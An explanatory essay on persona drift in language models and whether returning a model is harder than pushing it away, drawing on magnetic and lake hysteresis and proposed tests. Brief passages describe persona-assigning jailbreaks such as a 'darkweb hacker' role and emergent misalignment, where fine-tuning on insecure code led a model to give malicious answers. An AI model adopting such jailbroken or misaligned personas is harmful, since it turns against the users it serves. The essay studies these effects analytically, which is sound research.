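# Is it harder to return a language model from a drifted persona than to push it there?

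## Personas, drift, and the ways to cause and undo it

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, predicting what should come next from the text so far. The companies behind chatbots train these models to answer as one character, usually a helpful and even-tempered assistant. Most of the time the model stays in character, but a long conversation, further training, or interference with its internal calculations can make it drift. Whoever runs the model then has to bring the assistant back, which may take more work than causing the drift did.

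A user might spend ten turns coaxing an assistant into speaking as an ancient oracle inside a machine (a turn is one message from the user plus the model's reply), then tell it in the eleventh message to stop and answer normally. The next reply might be ordinary, or the oracle might keep resurfacing until the user has spent ten or even thirty turns correcting it. If the return took thirty turns when the drift took only ten, that would be one form of hysteresis, the dependence of a system's present state on its past. A milder outcome is easy to confuse with it. The model could drop the oracle at once but still answer questions about machine consciousness a little differently than it would in a fresh conversation. The earlier turns would then still be affecting its answers, even though the return took one turn and the drift took ten.

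### How a model comes to have a default character

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. Predicting text well requires some modelling of people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. Whether David writes a warm or tepid letter depends on what he wants and what Linda believes, so a model has to keep track of both to continue the story plausibly. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue text in many voices. It can even serve as a rough assistant if someone lays out its input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. One early method put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question.

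In post-training, developers then give the model dialogues of this kind and adjust it until the assistant's side reads the way they want. Marks and colleagues argue that this stage selects and refines one of the characters the model learned in pretraining, and that the others remain available. They use "persona" for any character a model can simulate. People usually use the word more narrowly, for the consistent character, traits and manner a chatbot shows, which by default are those of the assistant.

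If the account is right, pushing a model into being an oracle and returning it to the assistant both change which available character it plays, and neither character has to be built from scratch. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, say they are unsure how complete the account is, and in any case it does not settle which move is harder. In *The Assistant Axis*, a study of how assistant-like a model's internal state is at a given moment, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) suggest that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant. This does not settle the question either, because a loose tether would explain why models leave the character easily but could also make them slow to return. Little would pull them back, unless the other characters hold them even more loosely.

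The assistant persona may also be poorly defined. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) relays the view that post-training never coherently defines this character and the model fills the gaps with patterns from many different sources. To the extent this is true, "back to normal" is a vague target, so a test of return needs a firmer baseline, such as the same model's answers in a conversation where nobody pushed it.

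Drift here means any shift in behaviour away from the intended persona, whatever the cause, including sudden changes and changes that come from training. The usual definition of "persona drift" is narrower. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* defines it as a gradual movement away from the personality the provider specified, over the course of an interaction.

"Persona drift" can also mean that a model loses a role it was assigned. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way in studying models that play students with ADHD. A model that starts as a distractible teenager and slides into composed, orderly prose has drifted in this sense, but it has moved closer to the default assistant. Evidence that assigned roles fade therefore doesn't show that models drift away from the assistant persona.

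### Where a push can act, and what undoes it

A push is anything that causes the drift, and a return is anything done to restore the intended behaviour. Either can act on the text a model reads, on its internal calculations, or on the stored numbers that govern those calculations. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's possible behaviour as a landscape that the model travels through. Changing the text moves the starting point, interfering with the calculations deflects the path, and further training reshapes the landscape.

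**Context** is all the text a model reads before producing its next word, including its own earlier replies. It usually begins with a system prompt, where the developer sets out the model's character and rules. The user in the oracle example pushes the model through context, and so does someone who uses a jailbreak, an input designed to draw out behaviour that training taught the model to avoid. Some jailbreaks assign the model a character who would comply with harmful requests; Anthropic mentions a "darkweb hacker" in a plain-language summary of the Assistant Axis work. Others are strings of near-gibberish that a search procedure found.

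One way to return a model to its original persona is to add text, such as a user saying "stop" or a developer restating the rules. Leins and colleagues compare several wordings for their simulated students. In one, the model gets its whole persona description again. In another, it gets a fixed two-sentence reminder, and in a third, a second model writes a new correction based on how recent behaviour departs from the target. Each message is present for a single reply and then drops out of the record unless someone repeats it.

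The other way back is to remove text. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, the interface is stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with every request. The earlier replies in it need not have come from Claude. (An option now in beta lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation between requests for a short time, but the model still reads it.) A developer can therefore delete ten turns of oracle talk, and the model will no longer read them. If the model has no other memory, deleting them returns it completely, however long the push took, but it also removes everything else in those turns, which may include work the user wants to keep.

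**Activations** are the numbers a model computes internally while it reads and writes. Steering changes them directly. To find a direction for a trait, researchers typically run the model on text that displays the trait and on text that does not, average the activations in each case, and subtract one average from the other. While the model writes, they add a multiple of this direction, d, to the activations, h, at some layer of the network, so that h becomes h + m·d, where m is the steering strength. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) does this at layer 15 of a small Llama model from Meta. A return can mean setting m back to zero, or counter-steering, which uses a negative m to work against a drift that has some other cause.

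Switching steering off removes it completely from the model's computation, but the text the model wrote while steered stays in the context. If someone steers a model towards the oracle persona for five replies and then stops, the model still reads those five replies before it writes the sixth. A test of what steering itself leaves behind therefore has to clear that text too, or compare the model with one that reads the same text but was never steered.

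**Weights** are the stored numbers that determine how a model turns its context into activations and its activations into words. Training sets them, and in an ordinary conversation they stay fixed. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, and it comes in several forms:

- Supervised fine-tuning uses example requests paired with example replies, and adjusts the weights to make those replies more likely.
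- LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For each grid of weights it learns a correction in the form of two thin grids multiplied together. With a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 and thin grids 8 numbers wide, that means training 64,000 numbers where full fine-tuning would adjust 16 million.
- Preference training works from judgements about which of several replies is better. In the standard pipeline, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, developers start with supervised fine-tuning, then have people rank replies and train a second model to predict the rankings, then train the first model to score well with the second. They usually add a penalty for straying too far from a reference copy. Newer methods learn from the pairs of replies directly, without the second model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

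Developers use these techniques to create the assistant persona, but they can also undo it with them, sometimes by accident. One example is emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) credit the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and got malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

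A change to the weights lasts until someone changes them again. They can reverse it by fine-tuning the model further on good examples or by reloading a copy saved before the damage. Reloading restores the earlier model exactly and takes almost no effort. Removing a LoRA adapter does the same, unless someone has merged it into the main weights.

How easily a change can be undone depends partly on whether the intervention can be removed. Ostermann and colleagues state the common view that fine-tuning is hard to reverse and that methods which leave the weights alone are easy to reverse, and they remark that researchers rarely test this because the answer often seems trivial. The view is roughly right when reversal means removing the intervention, although fine-tuning is easy to reverse if the original model was saved, and a prompt is easy to reverse only for someone free to delete it. It is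 more useful to measure how hard the return is when removal is impossible or too expensive, because the return then has to work against a push that is still there. For example, a company may have fine-tuned a useful skill and a bad character into the same weights, or a user may be forty turns into a piece of work when the model's manner goes wrong.

### Measuring effort

Effort is measured in turns or words in a conversation, by strength in steering, and in examples or training steps in fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustment to the weights. There is no general way to convert between these measures. If ten turns of persuasion cause a drift and three hundred training examples reverse it, we can't tell from those figures whether the return was harder. The comparison makes sense when push and return use the same method and the same unit, such as turns of similar length or examples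 under the same training settings.

A steering strength of 5 means little by itself, because activations are larger in some layers than in others. Lu et al. and Wang et al. both express strength relative to the typical size of the activations at the layer they steer, so a push and a counter-push at that layer can at least be compared.

Damage to the model also matters when comparing the return with the push. Strong steering makes a model incoherent, so Wang and colleagues limit the strength to keep incoherent replies to at most a tenth of the total. Anthropic warns that constant steering towards the assistant risks hurting a model's capabilities. A return could take the same steering strength as the push and still do more damage to those capabilities.

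How hard the return appears also depends on when it counts as complete. Wang and colleagues count a reply as misaligned if it shows intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts, but not if it only expresses a wish for more power. By that measure, a model that had stopped giving malicious replies but still talked of wanting power would be fully back. Under a stricter measure, its return would be incomplete, and the effort needed to finish it would add to the measured difficulty.

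There is a partial exception to the lack of a common unit. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put context and steering on one scale. Their scale is the log-odds that the model answers in line with some target character, meaning the logarithm of the probability that it does divided by the probability that it does not. The formula is

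log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

where m is the steering strength and N the number of examples of the character in the context. The constant b reflects how likely the character was to begin with, and a and γ convert steering and examples into log-odds. Once the sum passes zero, the target character is more likely than not. The exponent makes each further example count for less. If α were 0.5, a hundred examples would contribute 10γ and four hundred would contribute 20γ, so doubling the effect would take four times the text. Cancelling the hundred by steering would take a strength of −10γ/a.

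That is a real exchange rate, but a local one. Bigelow and colleagues fit the constants to a model's observed behaviour, and the formula does not include training. Every example in their contexts illustrates the target character, so it remains open how much a correcting example would count relative to a corrupting one. The formula also has no term for history, so the same text and steering strength give the same odds whether the strength has just risen from zero or fallen from a much higher value. If steering showed hysteresis, a formula of this kind would fit the model's behaviour as the strength rose but mispredict it as the strength fell.

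## Hysteresis in magnets and lakes

A household thermostat might switch the heating on when the room cools to 18 °C and off when it warms to 22 °C. At 20 °C the heating could be on or off, depending on whether the room last reached 18 °C or 22 °C. This dependence on the past is a simple form of hysteresis. The room temperature is the control variable, the quantity that rises and falls. Between 18 °C and 22 °C the thermostat has two stable states, a property called bistability. Those two temperatures are its thresholds, the values at which one state disappears and the system moves to the other.

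Engineers build this gap in on purpose so that the heating doesn't switch on and off every few seconds. Magnets have such loops naturally, and many ecologists think some lakes do too. These systems are useful to look at before language models because their control variables are easy to name and measure. Magnets also show that a system's history can leave a lasting trace even when pushing it back is no harder than pushing it there.

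### Lag and loop

James Alfred Ewing coined "hysteresis" in 1881 from a Greek word for falling short or lagging behind, and used it to describe magnetic materials. The origin is a little misleading, since many authors now use the word only for something more than a lag.

Suppose a thermometer's reading x moves towards the true temperature u at a rate of (u − x)/τ, where τ is its response time. If the temperature rises steadily by v degrees a minute, the reading settles at vτ degrees too low. If it falls at the same rate, the reading settles at vτ degrees too high. With a response time of half a minute and a change of 2 degrees a minute, the thermometer reads 1 degree low on the way up and 1 degree high on the way down, so a graph of reading against temperature shows a loop 2 degrees wide. If the temperature changes ten times more slowly, the loop shrinks to 0.2 degrees, and if it stops changing,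 the reading catches up completely.

The thermostat's gap is 4 degrees wide however slowly the room warms or cools. In the strict sense, hysteresis means a rate-independent loop like this one. To tell it from a lag, one can repeat the experiment more slowly, or stop halfway and wait. The wait must be long compared with the system's response time, which is half a minute for the thermometer but can be more than a decade for a lake.

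### Once round a magnet

An unmagnetised bar of iron sits inside a coil of wire. The current in the coil sets the magnetic field, which is the control variable. Each atom in the bar is a tiny magnet, and the bar's magnetisation measures the extent to which the atoms point the same way.

As the field rises from zero, the magnetisation climbs steeply and then levels off, following the initial curve. When nearly all the atoms point along the field, the bar is at saturation and a stronger field adds almost nothing. If the field is then reduced, the magnetisation falls along a higher path than the one it climbed, and much of it remains when the field reaches zero. This remaining magnetisation, called the remanence, is why a permanent magnet works without a coil around it. Bringing the magnetisation to zero takes a field in the opposite direction, and the strength required is called the coercive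 field. A stronger reversed field saturates the bar the other way. Sweeping the field back again produces a mirror image of the same path, with the signs of the remanence and coercive field reversed.

Repeating the sweep never returns the bar to its starting state of no field and no magnetisation. Returning it there requires heating the bar, or applying an alternating field and gradually weakening it. Coercive fields vary widely between materials. Hard disks need a large one so that stray fields don't erase the data, while transformer cores need a small one because every trip round the loop wastes energy.

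The loop exists because neighbouring atoms in iron align one another. If most of them point up, each is under an upward influence from the rest even when the coil is off. The simplest mathematical treatment replaces an atom's actual neighbours with the average of all the atoms, hence its name, the mean-field model:

m = tanh((m + h)/T)

The magnetisation m runs from −1 (all down) to +1 (all up), h is the outside field, and T is the temperature, scaled so that iron stops holding any magnetisation of its own at T = 1. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between −1 and +1. The magnetisation m also appears on the right because the atoms' average alignment acts on each atom like an additional field. Without that term the equation would be m = tanh(h/T), and each field would give exactly one magnetisation, regardless of the iron's history.

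At T = 0.5 and no outside field, m can be +0.96 or −0.96. It can also be 0, but that state is unstable. If the magnet starts in the up state, a weak downward field changes m only slightly, and at h = −0.1 it is still +0.93. When m falls by a small amount, the right-hand side of the equation falls by that amount multiplied by (1 − m²)/T. While this factor is below one, the disturbance dies away and m recovers. Once the factor reaches one, m no longer recovers, which happens at m² = 1 − T, or m = 0.71. Solving the original equation for h gives h = T·artanh(m) − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At m = 0.71 this is 0.44 − 0.71, or about −0.27. At that field the up state disappears and m drops to −0.99. As the field is raised again, m stays negative until h reaches +0.27, and then it jumps to +0.99.

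The loop is symmetric. Starting from no field, a field of strength 0.27 turns the magnet down, and one of the same strength in the opposite direction turns it up again. The return takes exactly as much as the push because up and down are physically equivalent. The magnet still has hysteresis, since it stays in its last state when the field is switched off. Hysteresis of this kind means that a field is needed to return the magnet, but not necessarily a stronger one than the field that flipped it.

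The answer changes if the magnet normally sits in a weak field. With a constant field of +0.1, which favours the up state, flipping the magnet down takes an extra field of −0.37, and flipping it back up once that extra field is gone takes only +0.17. With a constant field of −0.1, pushing it down takes −0.17 and returning it takes +0.37, more than twice as much. With a constant field of +0.3, the magnet returns by itself as soon as the push ends. The loop is identical in all three cases and only the resting point differs. These figures assume that the push has stopped. If the magnet normally sits in no field and someone keeps applying −0.27, returning it takes +0.54, half to cancel the push and half to flip the magnet.

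Real iron rarely flips all at once. It consists of small regions, called domains, and the walls between them shift as the magnetic field changes, often in tiny jumps. In 1935 Ferenc Preisach proposed a model of the gradual loop that results. It treats the material as many switches like the thermostat's, each with its own "on" and "off" thresholds, and adds up their outputs. Other disciplines have since borrowed the model.

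Suppose four switches turn on at 1, 2, 3 and 4 and turn off at −1, −2, −3 and −4, and all of them start off. Raising the control variable to 2.5 turns on two of them, and both stay on when it goes back to zero. Lowering it to −1.5 turns off only one, and lowering it to −2 turns off the other. A weak push therefore leaves a smaller trace than a strong one and takes less to undo. If the "off" thresholds were −2, −4, −6 and −8 instead, each switch would take twice as much to turn off as to turn on. The Preisach model accommodates both sets of thresholds equally well, so even a perfect fit doesn't show which direction is harder, and that has to be measured.

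### Clear lakes and murky lakes

In shallow lakes, the control variable is the supply of nutrients, mainly phosphorus from sewage and farmland. The clear and murky states each create conditions that let them continue. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes how the plants covering the bottom of a clear lake help to keep it clear. They hold the sediment down, take up nutrients that would otherwise feed algae, and give the tiny animals that eat algae somewhere to hide from fish. In a murky lake, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to establish themselves. Waves and foraging fish stir up the bare mud, and fish eat so many of the algae-eaters that the algae bloom unchecked.

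Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, show how a loop follows from three assumptions: nutrients make water murkier, plants make it clearer, and plants die out when the water gets too murky. In a made-up example, the murkiness of a lake without plants equals its nutrient level, plants halve the murkiness, and they die out when it passes 10. As nutrients rise, the plants survive until the nutrient level reaches 20 and the murkiness reaches 10. Then they die out and the murkiness doubles to 20. Cutting the nutrients back to 15 doesn't bring the plants back, because the murkiness without them is 15, which leaves the bottom too dark for them to grow. They can return only when the nutrient level falls to 10.

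An equation for the phosphorus in the water makes this more exact:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

The left side is the rate at which x, the phosphorus held in suspended algae, changes over time. The load a is the phosphorus flowing in, and b is the rate at which phosphorus leaves the water. The last term, recycling within the lake, is tiny when x is small, rises steeply as x approaches 1, and then levels off. The equation is a special case of a model from Scheffer and colleagues, who credit its application to lakes to Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock's 1999 work on managing lakes that may change irreversibly.

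The phosphorus stops changing when a = bx − x²/(1 + x²). If that curve rises all the way, each load goes with a single state. If it rises, dips and rises again, some loads go with two stable states, and the thresholds lie at the turning points, where b = 2x/(1 + x²)². For b = 0.52 the turning points are at x = 0.31 and x = 0.96. Putting these back into the curve gives a load of 0.074, at which a clear lake collapses, and a load of 0.020, at which a murky lake recovers. Other removal rates give very different lakes:

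| Removal rate b | Clear lake collapses at load | Murky lake recovers at load | Kind of lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | no sudden collapse | no sudden recovery | reversible |
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 | hysteretic |
| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 | hysteretic |
| 0.48 | 0.062 | never | irreversible by load cuts |

The loop vanishes when b is above about 0.65, because recycling then never grows faster than removal. Below b = 0.5 the recovery threshold is negative, and since a load can't be negative, no reduction in load can reach it. I think the most important point for anyone managing a lake is how much depends on b.

 

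As b falls from 0.60 to 0.52, the cut in load needed to restore the lake grows from 12% to 73% of the load at which it collapsed.

The lake's loop is lopsided, unlike the magnet's. An experimenter can reverse a magnetic field, but a lake manager can at most cut the load to zero, and not even that far if part of it is natural. With b = 0.52 and a natural load of 0.01, a murky lake recovers once the pollution stops. If the natural load is 0.03, the lake stays murky even after all pollution stops, although it was clear at that load before the pollution began.

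A storm or a mass death of fish can also move a lake from one state to the other while the load stays the same. Whether it is harder to make the lake murky or to clear it again depends on the load. At b = 0.52 and a load of 0.05, the lake can rest at x = 0.13 (clear) or x = 1.31 (murky), and the dividing line between them is at 0.58. Making the clear lake murky takes a sudden addition of 0.45, and clearing it again takes a sudden removal of 0.73. At a load of 0.03, the resting points are 0.07 and 1.16 and the dividing line is at 0.75, so making the lake murky takes an addition of 0.68 and clearing it takes a removal of only 0.41.

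A shock can also restore the lake that load cuts can't. With b = 0.48 and no load, the murky state is stable at x = 1.33. A single removal that takes x below 0.75 would clear the lake for good.

A slow rise in the load can bring a lake close to collapse with little visible change, so that a modest shock is then enough to cause it. Scheffer and colleagues cite Lake Apopka in Florida. Changes in the surrounding farmland had made the lake vulnerable over the years, and a hurricane that destroyed its plants in 1947 probably set off the collapse. Anyone who counted only the hurricane as the push would underestimate what it took to turn the lake murky, and so would exaggerate how much harder it was to return it to its earlier state.

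Biomanipulation uses a shock to return a murky lake to its clear state. Managers remove much of the fish stock, or add predatory fish, so that algae-eaters multiply and fish stir up less mud. According to Scheffer and colleagues, experiments on whole lakes show that a brief, severe reduction in fish can clear a lake permanently if its nutrient level isn't too high.

### Lake Veluwe

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands is among the best-documented cases. Created by land reclamation in 1957, it covers about 3,000 hectares and averages 1.5 metres deep. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues analysed more than thirty years of its records in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*. At first the water was clear, and meadows of stoneworts, a group of plant-like algae, grew on the bottom. Waste water and farm streams then added nutrients to the lake. The stoneworts vanished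 around 1970, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and year-round blooms of cyanobacteria took over. The stoneworts did not start to come back until about 1990, when phosphorus was below 0.10.

The authorities had cut the phosphorus load in 1979, from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1, and had begun flushing the lake with cleaner water in winter. Phosphorus in the water and chlorophyll, the green pigment used to measure algae, promptly fell to about a quarter of their peaks. But the water stayed murky because wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, kept stirring up fine sediment that had built up on the lake bed. Ibelings and colleagues conclude that this sediment delayed the return to clear water more than the phosphorus stored in the lake bed did.

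A run of severe winters in the mid-1980s helped end the dominance of the cyanobacteria, and stoneworts then recolonised the shallows. For several years the water was clear above the plants and murky elsewhere. Between 1993 and 1998 commercial fishing reduced the bream from about 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. The stoneworts spread into deeper water, zebra mussels returned and filtered the water there, and from 1996 the whole lake was clear. Cutting the load alone had not cleared the whole lake in more than a decade, though Ibelings and colleagues say they can't be sure what would have happened without the fishing.

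The factor of two between 0.20 and 0.10 is only approximate. Regular phosphorus measurements began in 1969, and researchers estimated earlier plant cover from counts of the birds that eat the plants. By those estimates, stonewort cover had already fallen from six-tenths of the lake early in the 1960s to one-tenth in 1967, when phosphorus was probably about 0.17. Much of the loss may therefore have happened below 0.20. That still leaves a sizeable gap, but some of it could be lag. Stoneworts need years to build up a stock of spores and spread, and phosphorus was falling in the meantime, so they would have returned at a lower phosphorus level even if the lake had no second stable state. Holding phosphorus at 0.15 for a few decades would have settled whether it had one.

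### How common are such lakes?

Models readily produce these loops. *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes*, by Janse, Domis and colleagues, for instance, uses a detailed ecosystem model that often gives a lower critical load for recovery than for collapse. Field evidence is harder to find.

*Regime shifts, thresholds and multiple stable states in freshwater ecosystems* (Capon, Lynch and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 135 papers on freshwater systems that used terms such as "regime shift" and "threshold", a sample that should favour the theory. Fifty claimed evidence of abrupt change in a real system, but only 27 of these met basic standards, such as following the same place over time rather than comparing different places at one time. Ten of the 27 described possible hysteresis and two described irreversible change. The best evidence came from shallow temperate lakes,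 but even there the two states usually occurred at different nutrient levels, whereas bistability requires both states to be possible at the same level.

Of the 19 acceptable papers that reported non-linear change, only five followed a system after a temporary pressure had ended. The other 14 could show how a system changed under pressure but gave little evidence about how it recovered. Capon and colleagues also describe how a separate obstacle to recovery can be mistaken for hysteresis. Murky water may kill a lake's plants, and artificially steady water levels may then stop new ones from germinating, since many species need the water to drop first. The plants fail to return when the water clears, but the steady levels would have stopped new plants even in a lake that had never been murky.

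Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, went further and argued that the theory fails for shallow lakes too. They used 2,986 summer averages of nutrients and chlorophyll from 902 lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States, and averaged each lake's data over more and more years. If lakes sit in one of two states, averaging should leave two clusters, and a single line relating nutrients to chlorophyll should fit no better than before. If there is only one state, averaging should remove the year-to-year noise and the line should fit better. Simulated lakes with and without two states behaved as predicted.

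The real lakes matched the simulations with one state. Among the 99 lakes with enough data for five-year averages, phosphorus explained about 70% of the variation in chlorophyll in single years and 83% in the averages, with no sign of two clusters. Davidson and colleagues also cite long-term evidence that biomanipulated lakes turn murky again within five to ten years unless someone also cuts the nutrients. In *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023), their co-author Graeber concludes that adding predatory fish can't stabilise a shallow lake in the long run, because the lake has no second stable state.

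This is good evidence against a wide loop in the algae of most shallow lakes. It says less about narrower loops, or about plants. In the main simulation the two states exist at every nutrient level, while the theory predicts them only over a middle range. The researchers did repeat the analysis for a middle range, but that left 27 lakes with five-year averages. Lakes also differ in depth and size, so their thresholds probably differ too, and pooling them could blur two clusters into one. Lake Veluwe shows why the choice of chlorophyll matters. After 1979 its chlorophyll fell promptly with its phosphorus, as Davidson and colleagues would expect, while the water stayed murky and the plants stayed away for another decade. (The algae weren't wholly unaffected by the change of state, since there was less chlorophyll for each unit of phosphorus once the stoneworts had returned.)

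Ecologists have not settled whether shallow lakes show hysteresis. *Consistent stoichiometric long-term relationships between nutrients and chlorophyll-a across shallow lakes* extends the averaging approach to a large global set of lakes and proposes that the same relationships hold throughout. But *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, still treats shallow lakes as the standard example of a system with a tipping point and hysteresis. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes* describes the question as much debated, identifies the time scale of observation as the critical issue, and notes that properly testing for hysteresis in the lake it studies would require a longer record with several swings back and forth.

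Both sides accept that lakes can take a long time to respond. Davidson and colleagues point to delays of 10 to 15 years in fish and plants after nutrient levels change, which they attribute to long-lived fish, buried seeds and altered sediment. If these are only lags, as they argue, a lake will eventually clear as long as its nutrient load stays low. If the lake has a second stable state, it will stay turbid until the load falls below the recovery threshold or a shock pushes it into the clear state.

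A stuck lake and a slowly recovering one are hard to tell apart, even in the equation. With b = 0.52, a load of 0.018 is just below the recovery threshold, so the murky state no longer exists and the lake will eventually clear. But when x is near 0.96, inflow and recycling almost balance removal, so x falls very slowly. If the same lake without recycling would lose most of its excess phosphorus in two years, this one would take more than a century. Reducing the load to 0.010 would cut that time to about a third. A lake that is still murky ten years after a cut may therefore be either stuck or slowly recovering, and a deeper cut would help in both cases.

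## What would count as hysteresis in a language model

A magnet stores its history in its magnetisation, and a lake stores it in phosphorus, mud and plants. A language model's history also has to be stored somewhere. With unchanged weights and an empty context, nothing of a past conversation remains. Any memory must therefore sit in text the model still reads, in notes that a program has stored and will feed back, or in weights that training has changed. (Some chat products keep separate memory modules for such notes, according to *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026).)

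Experimenters can find out what sustains the drift by removing one possible cause at a time. They can also keep the user's messages and replace the model's drifted replies with neutral ones. If the drift disappears, the replies were sustaining it.

In steering, the control variable is the strength m, which can be raised and then lowered again. In conversation, the user can't weaken a message after sending it, because it stays in the context and becomes part of the state. It therefore helps to treat the strength of the current message as the control variable and all the earlier text as the state. *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (Griss Salas and King, 2026) gives a general framework in which the control input determines where a system can come to rest, and its starting state determines which of those places it reaches. Training examples resemble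 messages, since each one changes the weights and later examples act on the changed model.

The clean baseline is the same model's behaviour on the same question with no push in its history. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) measures how far a model still favours a wrong answer after a user has advocated and then withdrawn it. The paper subtracts the clean baseline because models favour some wrong answers even without pressure. A fresh conversation may not be a sufficient baseline, because in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, two copies of a model given neutral roles still moved over twenty turns towards a style typical of that model. After a long push, the fairer comparison is often an equally long conversation without one.

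Answers also vary for reasons unrelated to history. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, gave a Qwen model 256 school mathematics problems twice, changing only how many requests the hardware processed together, and 2.3% of its ordinary answers changed. A residue has to be larger than this noise to count as hysteresis.

### Four claims and their tests

"The model shows hysteresis" could mean any of these, in rising order of ambition:

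1. A residue remains after the push stops.
2. Sweeping the control variable up and then down gives two different curves.
3. Two stable states exist under the same conditions.
4. The return costs more than the push, in the same unit.

To test for a residue, researchers can ask the same questions in pushed and unpushed conversations after the push has ended. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) uses a simpler measure, which sorts each turn into one of two classes and counts how often each class follows the other. Suppose drifted replies follow drifted ones 70% of the time but follow intended ones only 20% of the time. The chance of staying in the same class is then 0.7 for drifted replies and 0.8 for intended ones, which add up to 1.5. With no carry-over, the sum would be 1. Mixing conversations on easy and difficult topics could also raise the sum above 1, so the conversations need to be alike. Even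 a genuine residue is a modest finding, because the pushing text is still in the context and models are built to use their context.

The test for two curves is to raise the steering strength in steps, say from 0 to 5, and then lower it again, waiting long enough at each step to rule out a lag before recording the behaviour.

In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, Subaharan (2026) gave a small model an external mood score, calculated from the words of the conversation and inserted into the prompt at every turn. The scripted conversation ran for 25 turns, with hostility from turn 6 and reconciliation from turn 14. Subaharan measured hysteresis as the area between the falling and recovering parts of the mood curve. This area was zero by construction when the score was not stored, 4.36 when it was stored, 6.85 when it also had moderate inertia,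 and 21.19 when it had high inertia.

These figures show that stored notes can carry history, but that memory was built into the experiment. Much of the effect is probably lag. At the highest inertia, the updating rule takes about 27 turns to halve a disturbance, ignoring the model's influence on its own mood score. The conversation ended before then, so the lack of recovery in that condition is only weak evidence that the model was stuck.

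Two stable states are harder to establish. The same model has to reach the same conditions from both the original persona and the drifted one, then stay under those conditions long enough for any lag to die away. The system prompt, current message and steering strength have to match, but the earlier text has to differ, because nothing would distinguish two runs with identical weights and text.

Jones provides the clearest example, using an artificial loop. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by one blended word, an average of all possible next words weighted by their probabilities. At each step, the model produces a new average, which replaces the previous one. With the same steering and the same temperature (a setting that controls how evenly the model spreads its probabilities), the loop writes "The existence" over and over from one start and "is it is it" from another. Jones ran the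 loop from several starts over a grid of 49,152 combinations of steering strength and temperature. Some runs began each combination from the final state of its neighbour, as when sweeping a magnetic field. Two families of repeating text both appeared at 9,675 combinations, about a fifth of the total. This is real bistability in a released model, but only the blended word changes between steps. Jones notes that ordinary generation, with its growing context, is a different system.

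*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes conversations with only one resting level. The researchers measured how far several models' word probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, their reference for staying on the user's goal. The divergence levelled off, and reminders of the goal lowered it. For one Llama model the estimated resting level fell from 20.4 to 17.6, although in some cases drift resumed after a reminder. They estimated these levels by fitting a straight line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next. Since a sloping straight line crosses zero only once, they couldn't have found a second resting level this way, even if there was one.

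*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* finds that each model ends up in a separate region. Bistability would require one model to settle in different regions under the same conditions, so this paper doesn't establish it either.

To test whether return is harder than the push, we compare the smallest push that takes behaviour past an agreed mark with the smallest correction that brings it back. The other three claims can all be true of a magnet that flips back as easily as it flipped, so they don't imply that return is harder. Return can also be harder without all three being true. If each correcting message counted half as much as each pushing message, undoing a push would take twice as many messages, even with no second stable state.

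### A toy conversation

The rules in this illustration are not based on measurements of any model. A score describes the model's behaviour, negative for the intended persona and positive for drift. Each user turn moves the score by 1 in the direction the user wants. The model's reply then moves it by 0.5 towards the side it was on before that turn, because the earlier replies are in the context and the model tends to continue in the same manner.

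The score starts at −4.25. While it is negative, each pushing turn raises it by only 0.5, and the ninth takes it to +0.25. The replies then add to the push, so two more turns take it to +3.25. On the way back, the replies partly offset each turn until the score crosses zero at the seventh, and add to the effect after that. The tenth turn takes the score to −4.75, past the start. The same message has a different effect on each side of zero, so history matters in this conversation, but the return is no harder than the push, since it takes ten turns and the push took eleven.

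If the replies instead pull by 0.8 on the drifted side and by only 0.2 on the intended side, six turns take the score from −4.25 to +0.55, and a seventh takes it to +2.35. Each correcting turn then lowers the score by only 0.2, so it takes twelve to bring it back below zero.

| Starting score | Reply's pull, intended / drifted | Turns out | Score reached | Turns to cross zero again | Turns to pass the start |
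|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.25 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 11 | +3.25 | 7 | 10 |
| −1.25 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 5 | +3.25 | 7 | 8 |
| −4.25 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 6 | +0.55 | 3 | 7 |
| −4.25 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 7 | +2.35 | 12 | 16 |
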